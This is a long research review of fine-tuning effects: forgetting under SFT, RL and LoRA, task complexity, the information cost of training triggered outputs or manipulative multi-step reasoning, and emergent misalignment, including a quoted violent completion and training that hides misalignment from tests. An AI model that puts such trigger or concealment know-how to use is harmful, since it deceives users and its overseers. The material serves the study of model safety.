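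With FINCH, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% on the new facts and its general average rose by 0.1 points. Across two models and three tasks, the falls in the general average added up to 61.9 points with ordinary SFT and 3.9 with FINCH. Qwen3-4B's stated confidence still became a less reliable guide to whether it was right after training with FINCH, but the decline was smaller than with ordinary SFT. The results are better evidence for the method than the proof is, because the proof gives only an upper limit and assumes a simpler training algorithm than the one Prashant and colleagues used.

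The learning rate also interacts with the *batch size*, the number of examples the model processes before each update. Smaller batches mean more updates in each pass through the data, which can make up for smaller steps. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, used this to challenge the case for on-policy training. When they taught Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, a lower rate with smaller batches reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points of general ability.

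Joshi and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had seen SFT cause the most forgetting, where Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer general-knowledge questions. Chen and colleagues had reported that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left the model short of the target score, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues found SFT settings that matched RL's gain with essentially no loss of general ability. The experiments in *RL's Razor* may have missed such settings, because their lowest SFT learning rate, 10⁻⁵, was ten times the low rate that Lin and colleagues used.

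On-policy training still had an advantage on one difficult task. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with *self-distillation*, in which a model answers a question and is trained to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that can see a worked solution. When they allowed at most a 3-point drop in general performance, SFT gained 7.3 points on bar exam questions and self-distillation gained 18.5. The two were about equal on chemistry and tool use. Self-distillation also worked well over a wider range of learning rates, but it could still cause severe forgetting at high rates.

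A lower learning rate can even make a model lose more of its old abilities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on written-out reasoning. After one pass through the data, its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate, but to 40.5% at a rate five times lower. A second pass at the lower rate raised the score only to 41.6%. The model may have been stuck partway through learning a new style of answer, which would explain why it lost so much of its instruction-following ability without getting the full benefit of the training. Developers therefore can't rely on a low rate without testing old abilities as well as the new one.

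### Does LoRA protect old abilities?

LoRA limits an update in another way, by training only a small addition to the frozen weights. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared it with full training on Llama-2-7B, after searching for a good learning rate for each. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully trained model solved 26.3% of a set of coding problems, and the best LoRA model solved 22.4%. On three tests of common sense and school science, the fully trained model scored 54.5% and the LoRA model 61.7%.

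A model that changes less will forget less, so LoRA and full training were also compared at equal new-task scores. For code, LoRA usually gave the better balance between learning and forgetting. With a large rank of 256, it matched full training on question-and-answer data and forgot less. For mathematics, full training had a slight advantage, and rank-256 LoRA forgot almost as much. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also reports less forgetting with LoRA when both methods fit the new data equally well, but at high learning rates LoRA could forget more than full training.

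Later results make LoRA look less protective. When Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors, LoRA reached 82.3% accuracy but lost 7.4 points of general ability, compared with 9.6 for full SFT. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA substantially reduced old abilities, and that penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for the old tasks recovered roughly 4 points. Marek and colleagues saw LoRA learn less and forget more than full training.

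Poorly chosen learning rates probably explain some of these differences. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full training, and Lin and colleagues used the same rates for both. At the low rate, their LoRA models averaged only 18% on the medical task, compared with 53% for full training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much LoRA would forget if it had learned the task properly. LoRA tends to reduce forgetting, but the rank, the learning rate and the task can outweigh its effect.

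### Does RL narrow the range of problems a model can solve?

The main objection to calling RL gentle is that it may make some solutions disappear. Most tests of forgetting score one answer per question, so they would miss a rare but correct solution that the model no longer finds. *Pass@k* can detect this. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem within k tries is

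1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of tries and another in 2%, and RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on the first try rises from 16% to 45%. But with 128 tries, the original model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@128 is about 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

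Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models did better than their original models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning when given one try or a few, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. The original models were also already fairly likely to produce the reasoning that the RL-trained models used, which suggests that RL mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

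Lucky guesses could explain some of the original models' success in mathematics, since a model with many tries may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The coding results are even stronger evidence, because a guess will rarely pass a full set of software tests.

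GRPO has an obvious weakness that could cause this. It scores each answer by

(reward − group average) / (spread of rewards in the group),

with a tiny constant added to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards equal the average, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries will give a group of 64 answers with no success about 94% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model and may make the rare solution rarer.

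In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed that a training process that includes RL can widen the range of problems a model can solve. They gave each model 256 tries at every training problem, then picked 20 that it solved rarely or not at all. They used SFT to train the model on a stronger model's solutions to these, then applied RL on problems of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than in the original models, whereas with ordinary RL it was 0.5 points lower.

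These results are more consistent with the objection than they might seem. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can extend what a model can solve, so much of the gain may come from the teacher. But a fall of 0.5 points with ordinary RL is too small to show much narrowing, particularly as two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each. Cai and colleagues also cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled RL extended the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues tested open models with at most 32 billion weights, so their results do not set a limit on what RL can achieve.

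SFT can reduce variety too. In Biderman and colleagues' coding experiments, full fine-tuning left the model with a limited set of solutions, while LoRA kept a wider range, closer to the original model's.

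## How much more must a model learn for harmful multi-step reasoning than for a fixed output?

A model that prints a set sentence after a trigger word has to learn only the word and the sentence. A shopping assistant that steers customers towards whatever earns the seller most has to compare products, work out what each customer believes and build a persuasive argument. The assistant could probably do all of these things already for honest purposes. If so, it has little to learn despite the more complex task, and learning it might not displace more of its old abilities than the simpler behaviour would.

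### When, what and how

A learned behaviour has three parts: detecting when to act, the content of the output, and the computation that produces it. To produce the set sentence, the model has to detect the trigger word and output the same tokens every time, which takes almost no computation. The shopping assistant has to detect that a customer is choosing between products, then compute nearly everything it writes, because every conversation is different and training can't supply the words in advance.

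A fixed output of ten tokens contains at most about 170 bits, because picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂ 128,000 bits, or about 17. An ordinary English sentence of that length contains fewer, because the model can already predict part of it. If the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 1/16, each token takes about 4 bits and the sentence takes about 40.

The model must also learn the condition that triggers the behaviour. A single-token trigger adds 17 bits. A vaguer condition, such as any question about the law, may add very little information if the model already represents that topic internally, but may take many examples to learn if it doesn't. Even at 200 bits in total, the behaviour would use only about one part in 80 million of what a model with 8 billion weights can store.

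Computation is much harder to measure, because nobody can directly count the bits a skill takes up in a network. But researchers can measure how much must be added to a model before it performs a task well.

### The shortest program for a task

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the *task complexity* of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

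C(T, δ) = min { length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ }.

A program that solves school mathematics problems on its own must contain everything needed to understand English, plan a solution and calculate, but one that can use a trained model may need only a few instructions. The complexity given the model, C(T, δ | θ), where θ is the model's weights, counts the program but not the model. The difference between this and the complexity without the model is how much information the model contains about the task.

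Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote their programs in Python. Each program's length included the script and any text, training data or weights stored in it, but not standard software libraries. Some programs contained a prompt with worked examples, some contained training examples and trained the model on them before answering, and some contained a trained LoRA adapter. The team compressed the text using the model itself, so tokens to which the model assigned high probability took few bits.

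They tried many programs of each kind and kept the shortest for each score. Nobody can prove that a shorter one doesn't exist, so all the results are upper limits. The measure also ignores running time, so a short program may need hours of training.

On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, three pretrained models got between 2.6% and 29.6% right with no adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), only about 26 times the length of the ten-token sentence, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs were prompts, so this one probably didn't change the model's weights. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, or 275 times as many.

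Translation from English to French gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. But top scores for following instructions took slightly more than 10 million bits in all three models, even though obeying a rule about the form of an answer seems easier than solving a mathematics problem. Task complexity measures how far a task is from what the model already does, rather than how hard the task seems to people.

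The program needed for a high score became much shorter after *post-training*, the steps, such as instruction tuning, that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. With random weights, Olmo3-7B could not get above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining it reached 67.6%, but only with a program of 5 million bits, and its best score for following instructions required 25 million. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score on either task.

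Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, so it had gained something that no program had got out of the pretrained model. Part of both effects may come from practice, because the post-training data included training examples for the two benchmarks.

### Is post-training superficial?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that the training which turns it into an assistant teaches it which formats to use with people. Their main evidence was that training on 1,000 examples could make a pretrained model good at following instructions. If the hypothesis is right, later training may only have to select among abilities the model already has.

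Critics have pointed out that a thousand examples are far too few for many tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues, and separately Lambert, found that performance keeps improving with much more training. Chen, Perin and colleagues retrained only the last step of a model, which turns its internal state into token scores. This was not enough for reasoning tasks, so they concluded that reasoning takes more than superficial knowledge.

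Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis was too vague to test. They restate it as the claim that, given a pretrained model, short programs can achieve high scores on many complex tasks. The critics' evidence is compatible with this claim, since a task can have a short program that scores 72% but require a very long one to score 80%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that retraining only the last step of Olmo3-7B gave long programs with low scores. Retraining only that step is therefore a poor way to adapt a model, and its failure doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

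Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to measuring how much a model has learned by how much its weights change. Liu and colleagues had compressed the change from fine-tuning to about one bit per weight and took this as a sign of how little the model had learned. For SmolLM3, one bit per weight comes to 3 billion bits. The largest training set in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments took only about 30 million bits, a hundred times fewer, so the weight change greatly overstates how much information the model needed.

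Their definition makes the hypothesis clearer but easier to satisfy, because it doesn't specify how short the program or how high the score must be. Evidence from inside models is also mixed. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, researchers have traced refusals to particular components in some models. This fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that post-training changes only style or leaves reasoning untouched everywhere.

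*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests the idea on reasoning. The researchers had a pretrained model generate the text, while a model trained to reason determined when each kind of reasoning step was due. At those moments, they added a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers, to the pretrained model's internal activations to produce that kind of step. If the combination does as well as the reasoning model, then reasoning training mostly taught the model when to use steps it already had, which is the conclusion in the title. However, the researchers fitted the vectors to the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors may also have carried over some of its skill.

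### Mathematics in 26 bytes

An update hardly larger than the ten-token sentence can make a model better at mathematics. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant with about 7.6 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

Ordinary LoRA can't produce such a small update, because even at rank 1 it trains about 3 million numbers in a model of this size. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each table of weights W to

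W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the strongest patterns in W, and P₁, P₂ and so on are fixed random tables. Training adjusts only v₁, v₂ and so on, and many tables in the network can share these values.

With RL, the model scored 91% on GSM8K after training 13 parameters and 95% after training 120. With SFT, it scored 83% and 84%. The paper gives two different scores for the model before training, so the effect of training 13 parameters is uncertain. The 76% in the text would mean that RL added 15 points and SFT added 7. The 88.2% in the main results table would mean that RL added about 3 points and SFT lowered the score by about 5.

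The same table lists 76.0% for the smaller Qwen model with 3 billion weights, so the figure in the text may be wrong. But the 88.2% came from another group's experiments, perhaps under different test conditions. Whichever baseline is right, RL did better than SFT with an update of the same size.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, training the 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training every weight raised it to 55.2%. The tiny update therefore seems to have produced about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight. However, these baselines also came from the other group, and at least one looks low. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the score rose from 64.6% to 74.6%. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model before this training 75.5% on MATH, the larger benchmark that MATH500 comes from. A different prompt or scoring method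 might therefore change the score as much as the training did.

Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT does worse because it has to fit the wording of every example solution, and 13 numbers can't store much wording. RL provides far less information about each answer, but all of it concerns success. On GSM8K, the model wrote four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. Each of these 90,000 answers was marked right or wrong, which gave the model at most 90,000 bits. The wording varied between attempts, and only features associated with success affected the update consistently.

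The 26-byte update is very unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic. Morris and colleagues think the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by making answers longer. Differences between models support this view. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five. This may be because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models also needed smaller updates to get close to their best scores, which is consistent with their already having more of the ability.

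*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found the same pattern with less extreme updates. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. This held across several types of task and model families, so the pattern is not limited to mathematics.

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, used LoRA and RL to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. For about nine dollars, they raised its score on 30 competition problems from 23% to 43%. They suggest that LoRA quickly taught the model the format that RL rewarded and left its knowledge mostly unchanged. However, the gain is six problems and was measured on the best of several saved versions, so some of it may be luck.

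### From benign tasks to harmful ones

All of these experiments used benign tasks, such as mathematics, translation and following instructions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues mention unsafe abilities only as something others could measure in future. Applying the results to harmful reasoning is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one for behaviours like the shopping assistant's, because honest assistants also compare products and write persuasive arguments.

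If a model can already do every step, training only has to change when it uses them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can take so little information. Suppose a model has 1,024 rules for answering a question and considers them equally likely. An example that fits only one of them identifies the right rule and supplies log₂ 1,024, or 10, bits. The amount of information depends on how many rules there are to choose from, so picking a complicated rule takes no more than picking a simple one.

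They measure what a model learns by its *excess description length*, which adds up how much worse the model predicted each training example, before learning from it, than it predicts new examples at the end:

EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples).

If a model's losses on four examples were 6, 3, 2 and 1 bits and its final loss is 1 bit, subtracting the final loss from each shows that it has absorbed 5 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 8 bits that help with new cases. Memorising random labels gives a total near zero because it doesn't help with new cases. Learning a new answer format can raise the total sharply early in training, so the recommended practice is to score only the part of the output that contains the answer.

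*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and finds that bringing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. The paper also concludes that a model that has a dangerous ability but hasn't received the right prompt poses a very different safety risk from one that lacks the ability.

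If the model can't do one of the steps, training has to build the missing ability. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task that requires many separate pieces of knowledge, where each training example shows one piece at random. With 100 pieces, the model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all, because later examples mostly repeat pieces it has already seen. It also has to store every piece, whereas choosing an existing rule requires storing only the choice.

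The training method alone doesn't show whether training created a new ability or brought out an old one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that SFT sometimes creates new abilities and RL sometimes only brings out old ones. Researchers therefore have to test each step separately before the harmful training, ideally with several prompts and many tries.

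A model may also be able to do each step but fail to complete the whole sequence. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k steps succeed is pᵏ. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps in 82% of attempts. If training lowers its reliability to 97% per step, it completes them in 54%. The same damage would hardly affect its ability to output a fixed sentence, which requires none of those steps. Harmful reasoning depends on the same general abilities as honest work, so training that damages those abilities also makes the harmful behaviour less reliable.

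*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that learning a harmful behaviour can damage a model's other abilities. Training coding agents in a harmful behaviour within multi-step work first lowered their ordinary task scores, and brief further RL recovered most or all of the loss. The RL may have brought back ability that was only hidden, or it may have taught the agents something new. The harmful action was set in advance, so the result concerns a fixed output within a long task more than harmful reasoning.

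### Few bits can change many outputs

A behaviour that takes few bits to learn should cause little forced forgetting, in which a model with no spare capacity has to give something up to make room. A model would have to be extremely close to its capacity for 200 bits to matter in this way. Learning the behaviour could still displace other abilities for reasons unrelated to capacity.

The size of an update doesn't limit unprotected forgetting, because even a small update can change many outputs. Suppose training adds 5 to a model's score for the token "True" at every position. This multiplies the token's odds by e⁵, or about 148, so wherever "True" had a probability of 1%, it now has a probability of about 60%. The change is a single number that takes only 16 bits to store, but it would ruin nearly every answer.

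The 13-number update had a similarly broad effect in a real model, but a beneficial one. It raised the score on all six mathematics benchmarks. One steering vector can likewise change a model's behaviour on many kinds of prompt. An update this small can help or harm many tasks, and we can't tell which from its size.

A large update can also cause little forgetting. Marek and colleagues' Llama model had a lot to learn about Verilog, but it forgot almost nothing when training also penalised changes to its other outputs.

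Training a model to produce a fixed sentence only after a trigger can also limit the damage, but the training data must include enough ordinary prompts with ordinary answers. Otherwise, training doesn't penalise the model for producing the sentence everywhere. The shortest description of the data may then be "always output this sentence", which takes even fewer bits than the intended behaviour because it leaves out the trigger.

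Average scores can fail to reveal both a new behaviour and the loss of some old abilities. In Donoway and colleagues' analysis, a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs improves the average loss by πΔ. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, learning a 170-bit response to it improves the average by 0.00017 bits per prompt. Losing an ability that the model needs just as rarely could have an equally small effect on the average.

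### Fixed and reasoned refusals

The best experiment would be to train one copy of a model to give a fixed harmful output and another to carry out harmful multi-step reasoning, then measure forgetting in both with the same tests. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiments compare two ways of teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, one with fixed reasoning and one with reasoning that depends on the request.

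In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They trained one on 1,000 harmful requests, each followed by the same short thought, that it should not answer, and then a refusal. They trained the other on 1,000 harmful requests with long, varied reasoning before the answer. Each version went through its data five times, and training could change all of its weights.

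| Version of s1.1-32B | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Fixed short thought | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Long, varied reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The fixed thought contained far less information but caused more than four times the loss. It left the model below the 40.8% that its parent had scored before any reasoning training. This is probably because the model learned to cut its thinking short and then did so on mathematics and science questions as well.

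The two versions had not learned to refuse equally well, which weakens the comparison. The version with the fixed thought gave almost no harmful answers, while the other still gave them to nearly a third of the harmful requests. Training the other version until it refused as often might have reduced its reasoning ability much more. The fixed thought also did more damage in two other models with the same parent model, but it stopped more harmful answers in those models too.

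*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) repeated the contrast on seven smaller models, using LoRA and a lower learning rate. This table gives each trained model's change in average score on four reasoning tests, in points, and the share of harmless requests it refused.

| Model | Reasoning: fixed | Reasoning: varied | Harmless refused: fixed | Harmless refused: varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
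| Qwen3-0.6B | −4.3 | −5.1 | 83.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.9 | −3.9 | 61.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | −0.5 | 32.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.9 | +2.6 | 37.6% | 1.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −0.9 | −0.2 | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-7B | −1.5 | +0.1 | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-8B | −4.7 | −3.6 | 50.0% | 1.6% |

The large loss that Huang and colleagues saw did not appear, plausibly because the training was gentler, though the models were also smaller. Neither kind of refusal was always worse for reasoning, but the fixed refusals spread much further to harmless requests. Before training, none of the seven models refused more than 5.2% of these requests. The reasoning scores showed almost none of this change.

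The two datasets differed in more than the form of the refusal, so Lee and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They had R1-Distill-8B write its own reasoned refusals, then trained one version of the model on the refusals with their reasoning and another on the refusals without it. Both training sets kept the reasoning in answers to harmless requests. The average reasoning score was 67.6% when the refusals included reasoning, about the same as before training, and 64.1% when they did not. Lee and colleagues suspect that switching between reasoning and not reasoning disrupted the model's usual behaviour. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the reasoning from the refusals lowered the score from 44.0% to 42.0%.

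The source of the training text can matter more than its amount. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety data generated by R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of about the same size from another family. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, compared with half a point when it was trained on data it had generated itself in the same way.

The number of new bits in the text does not seem to explain this. A model can easily predict its own writing, and Qwen3-1.7B gave each token of its own safety data a typical probability of about 1/1.55, or 0.6 bits per token. For STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples written with the help of a larger model, the typical probability was about 1/7.35, or 2.9 bits per token. But training on STAR-1 did not lower the model's score on the reasoning tests, which was 64.9% before training and 65.0% after.

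## Does a narrow behaviour stay narrow?

After Lee and colleagues taught their models fixed refusals, the models also refused harmless requests. Harmful behaviour can spread further, to subjects absent from the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws. Its answers to unrelated questions then included statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. The researchers named this effect *emergent misalignment*.

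### From insecure code to violent answers

The training examples paired ordinary requests for programming help with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions. But Betley and colleagues chose those eight after seeing that the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better estimate of how far the behaviour had spread.

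Training on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Insecure code may not be enough either. In another control, the users asked for insecure code for an educational purpose, so providing it was helpful. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated this control and found that the models gave misaligned answers only 0.6% of the time under ordinary prompts. The rate rose to 7.3% when the prompt resembled the educational requests in the training data, and to 25.2% on a question about being ruler of the world. The educational purpose had partly hidden the misalignment instead of preventing it.

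Those models had learned from code that Claude wrote. When the code came from GPT-4.1, the model being trained, the rate under the same prompts was only 0.05%. But when the users gave no educational purpose, code from either source caused broad misalignment. Training a model on its own outputs therefore doesn't reliably stop a narrow behaviour from spreading, although it often reduces forgetting.

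Emergent misalignment can come from a very small change to a model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it that way in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, using examples of risky financial advice. In the formula W' = W + AB, rank 1 means that A is a single column and B a single row. For an input x, the adapter adds

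(B · x) A

to the output. B · x is one number, so the adapter can only push the model's activations along one fixed line, further for some inputs than for others. In principle this could still produce a narrow behaviour, if B · x were large for financial questions and near zero for everything else. Ordinary training didn't produce such an adapter.

Training on other subjects can also affect the code a model writes. *SoK* (2025) reports that Llama and Qwen models wrote code with more security flaws after training on data that contained no code. Hazardous training text raised the number of flaws by 34%, more than double the effect of benign text. The code worked as well as before or better, so a developer who checked only that it worked would have missed the change.

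### Which models it affects

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion weights on insecure code, and trained copies on secure code for comparison. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 continued "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described confronting the person with a gun, making them beg for their life and shooting them.

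Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B scored significantly worse than their copies trained on secure code in both training runs. Three other models did so in one run, and seven in neither. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B each have more than 200 billion weights, and across all the models the effect grew with size. But that correlation depends mostly on a few very large models, so it is little evidence of how size matters among smaller ones. Models that started with better alignment scores also fell further, but their scores had more room to drop.

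When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 small models became misaligned. Some of this misalignment may not show that the behaviour spread, because many of the test sentences concern safety and harm, topics close to what the medical data taught. Seven of the 12 also scored lower on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, which is better evidence that the training affected other subjects.

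Models trained on insecure code usually became broadly misaligned late, after they had learned most of the coding task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding behaviour by step 8 of 40, when it was still about as aligned as the version trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the researchers found an earlier version of the model that had learned at least 90% of the task and was not measurably misaligned. They could not stop GPT-4o's training early, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of its task performance.

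Stopping early did not work for medical advice. Misalignment appeared after about 39% of the training on average, and no version of a model learned 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Even with code, early stopping seems to have hidden the misalignment in Qwen3-235B more than it prevented it. The early version had shown no measurable misalignment, but it behaved much like the fully trained one when Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, which are designed to bring out bad behaviour.

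### Why the broad behaviour is easier to learn

A model could give bad medical advice and still answer all other questions as it did before. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why training doesn't usually produce such a model, in work that led to *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, then tried to confine the behaviour to medicine.

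| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a KL penalty on other subjects | up to 65% | 0% |

Mixing good advice into the training data did not teach the model the narrow behaviour alone. When bad advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became broadly misaligned. When it made up less, the model learned neither the narrow behaviour nor the broad one well.

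The KL penalty worked much better. Soligo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as questions and answers about other subjects, such as finance. They penalised any difference between the trained model's output probabilities on these examples and the original model's. The same kind of penalty protected Llama's general knowledge while it learned Verilog. A model trained with a weak penalty gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the trained weights, so the penalty had only hidden the broad behaviour. Scaling up the weights did not bring it out when the penalty was strong.

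The model therefore had the capacity to learn the narrow behaviour, but the behaviour was unstable. When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training on bad medical advice, the model became broadly misaligned again.

To see why, they trained narrow and broad versions of a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at the same layer. They then scaled each one up and down to find the size at which it best predicted the bad medical advice. At their best sizes, the broad versions had a lower loss on the medical data than the narrow ones, and they usually changed the model less.

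The researchers also tested how well each version withstood noise. They replaced the trained numbers x with

x' = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets how much of it to add. At every noise level, the loss rose more in the narrow versions. A training process that makes many small, imperfect updates is more likely to settle on a solution that tolerates errors.

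One proposed reason is that a narrow model has to apply a condition, "only if the question is medical", and pays heavily when it gets this wrong. Suppose a broadly misaligned model always gives the next word of the bad advice a probability of 0.6. Its average loss is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. A narrow model gives that word a probability of 0.65 when it recognises a medical question, but only 0.001 when it doesn't. If it misses 5% of medical questions, its average loss is

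0.95 × ln(1/0.65) + 0.05 × ln(1/0.001) = 0.75.

The narrow model does better on 95% of the examples but has a higher average loss. Its average loss would be lower only if it missed fewer than about 1.2% of medical questions.

One objection to this explanation is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. Even a model that treated every doubtful case as medical would not have to become harmful in conversations about history. A second objection is that Soligo and colleagues found a steering vector that produced bad advice only on medical questions, even though the vector is the same for every question and so contains no condition. The model's later layers must have combined the vector with what they already computed about the subject.

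A simpler explanation is that pretraining already gave the model an efficient way to represent harmful behaviour in general. The broad versions changed the model's outputs about twice as much as the narrow ones, measured by KL divergence, even on medical questions. If one direction in the activations has such a strong effect, small updates will reach it early, before the model has learned any condition on when to use the behaviour. This fits the finding that choosing a rule the model already has takes few bits, but it doesn't explain why pretraining produces such a direction.

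Training repeatedly on a tiny dataset can also keep the behaviour narrow. This worked with about four different examples for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter. The models probably memorised the examples instead of learning what they had in common. But they gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### How well the evidence holds up

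Rao and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work suggests. They trained their Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, and 40 safe examples were enough to reverse most of this. The second round of risky advice had little effect, so the safe examples may have made the model resistant to it.

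The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened them to match, the second round of training on risky advice made the model misaligned again. The difference in length therefore explains the apparent immunity, but not the misalignment, which they reproduced. Their evidence comes mostly from one model and one dataset, and they tested general behaviour on only eight questions, but it is still a good reason to distrust any claim that a few examples can permanently cure a model of misalignment.

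Rao and colleagues found no reliable sign of the change inside the model. Turner and colleagues had seen the adapter's weights turn sharply in a new direction as the model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, around step 200, but it did not coincide with the change in the model's answers. They also found no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The misaligned model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, which is different from helping people who ask for something harmful.

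Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training schedules that might avoid the problem. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell while training a 32-billion-weight Qwen model to give risky financial advice, then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and safer general answers. On 24 questions, the best such run was 16 or 17 points safer on a 100-point scale, but the difference shrank steadily as they added questions, so most of it was probably noise. In most of their experiments, lower training loss went with more harmful general answers.

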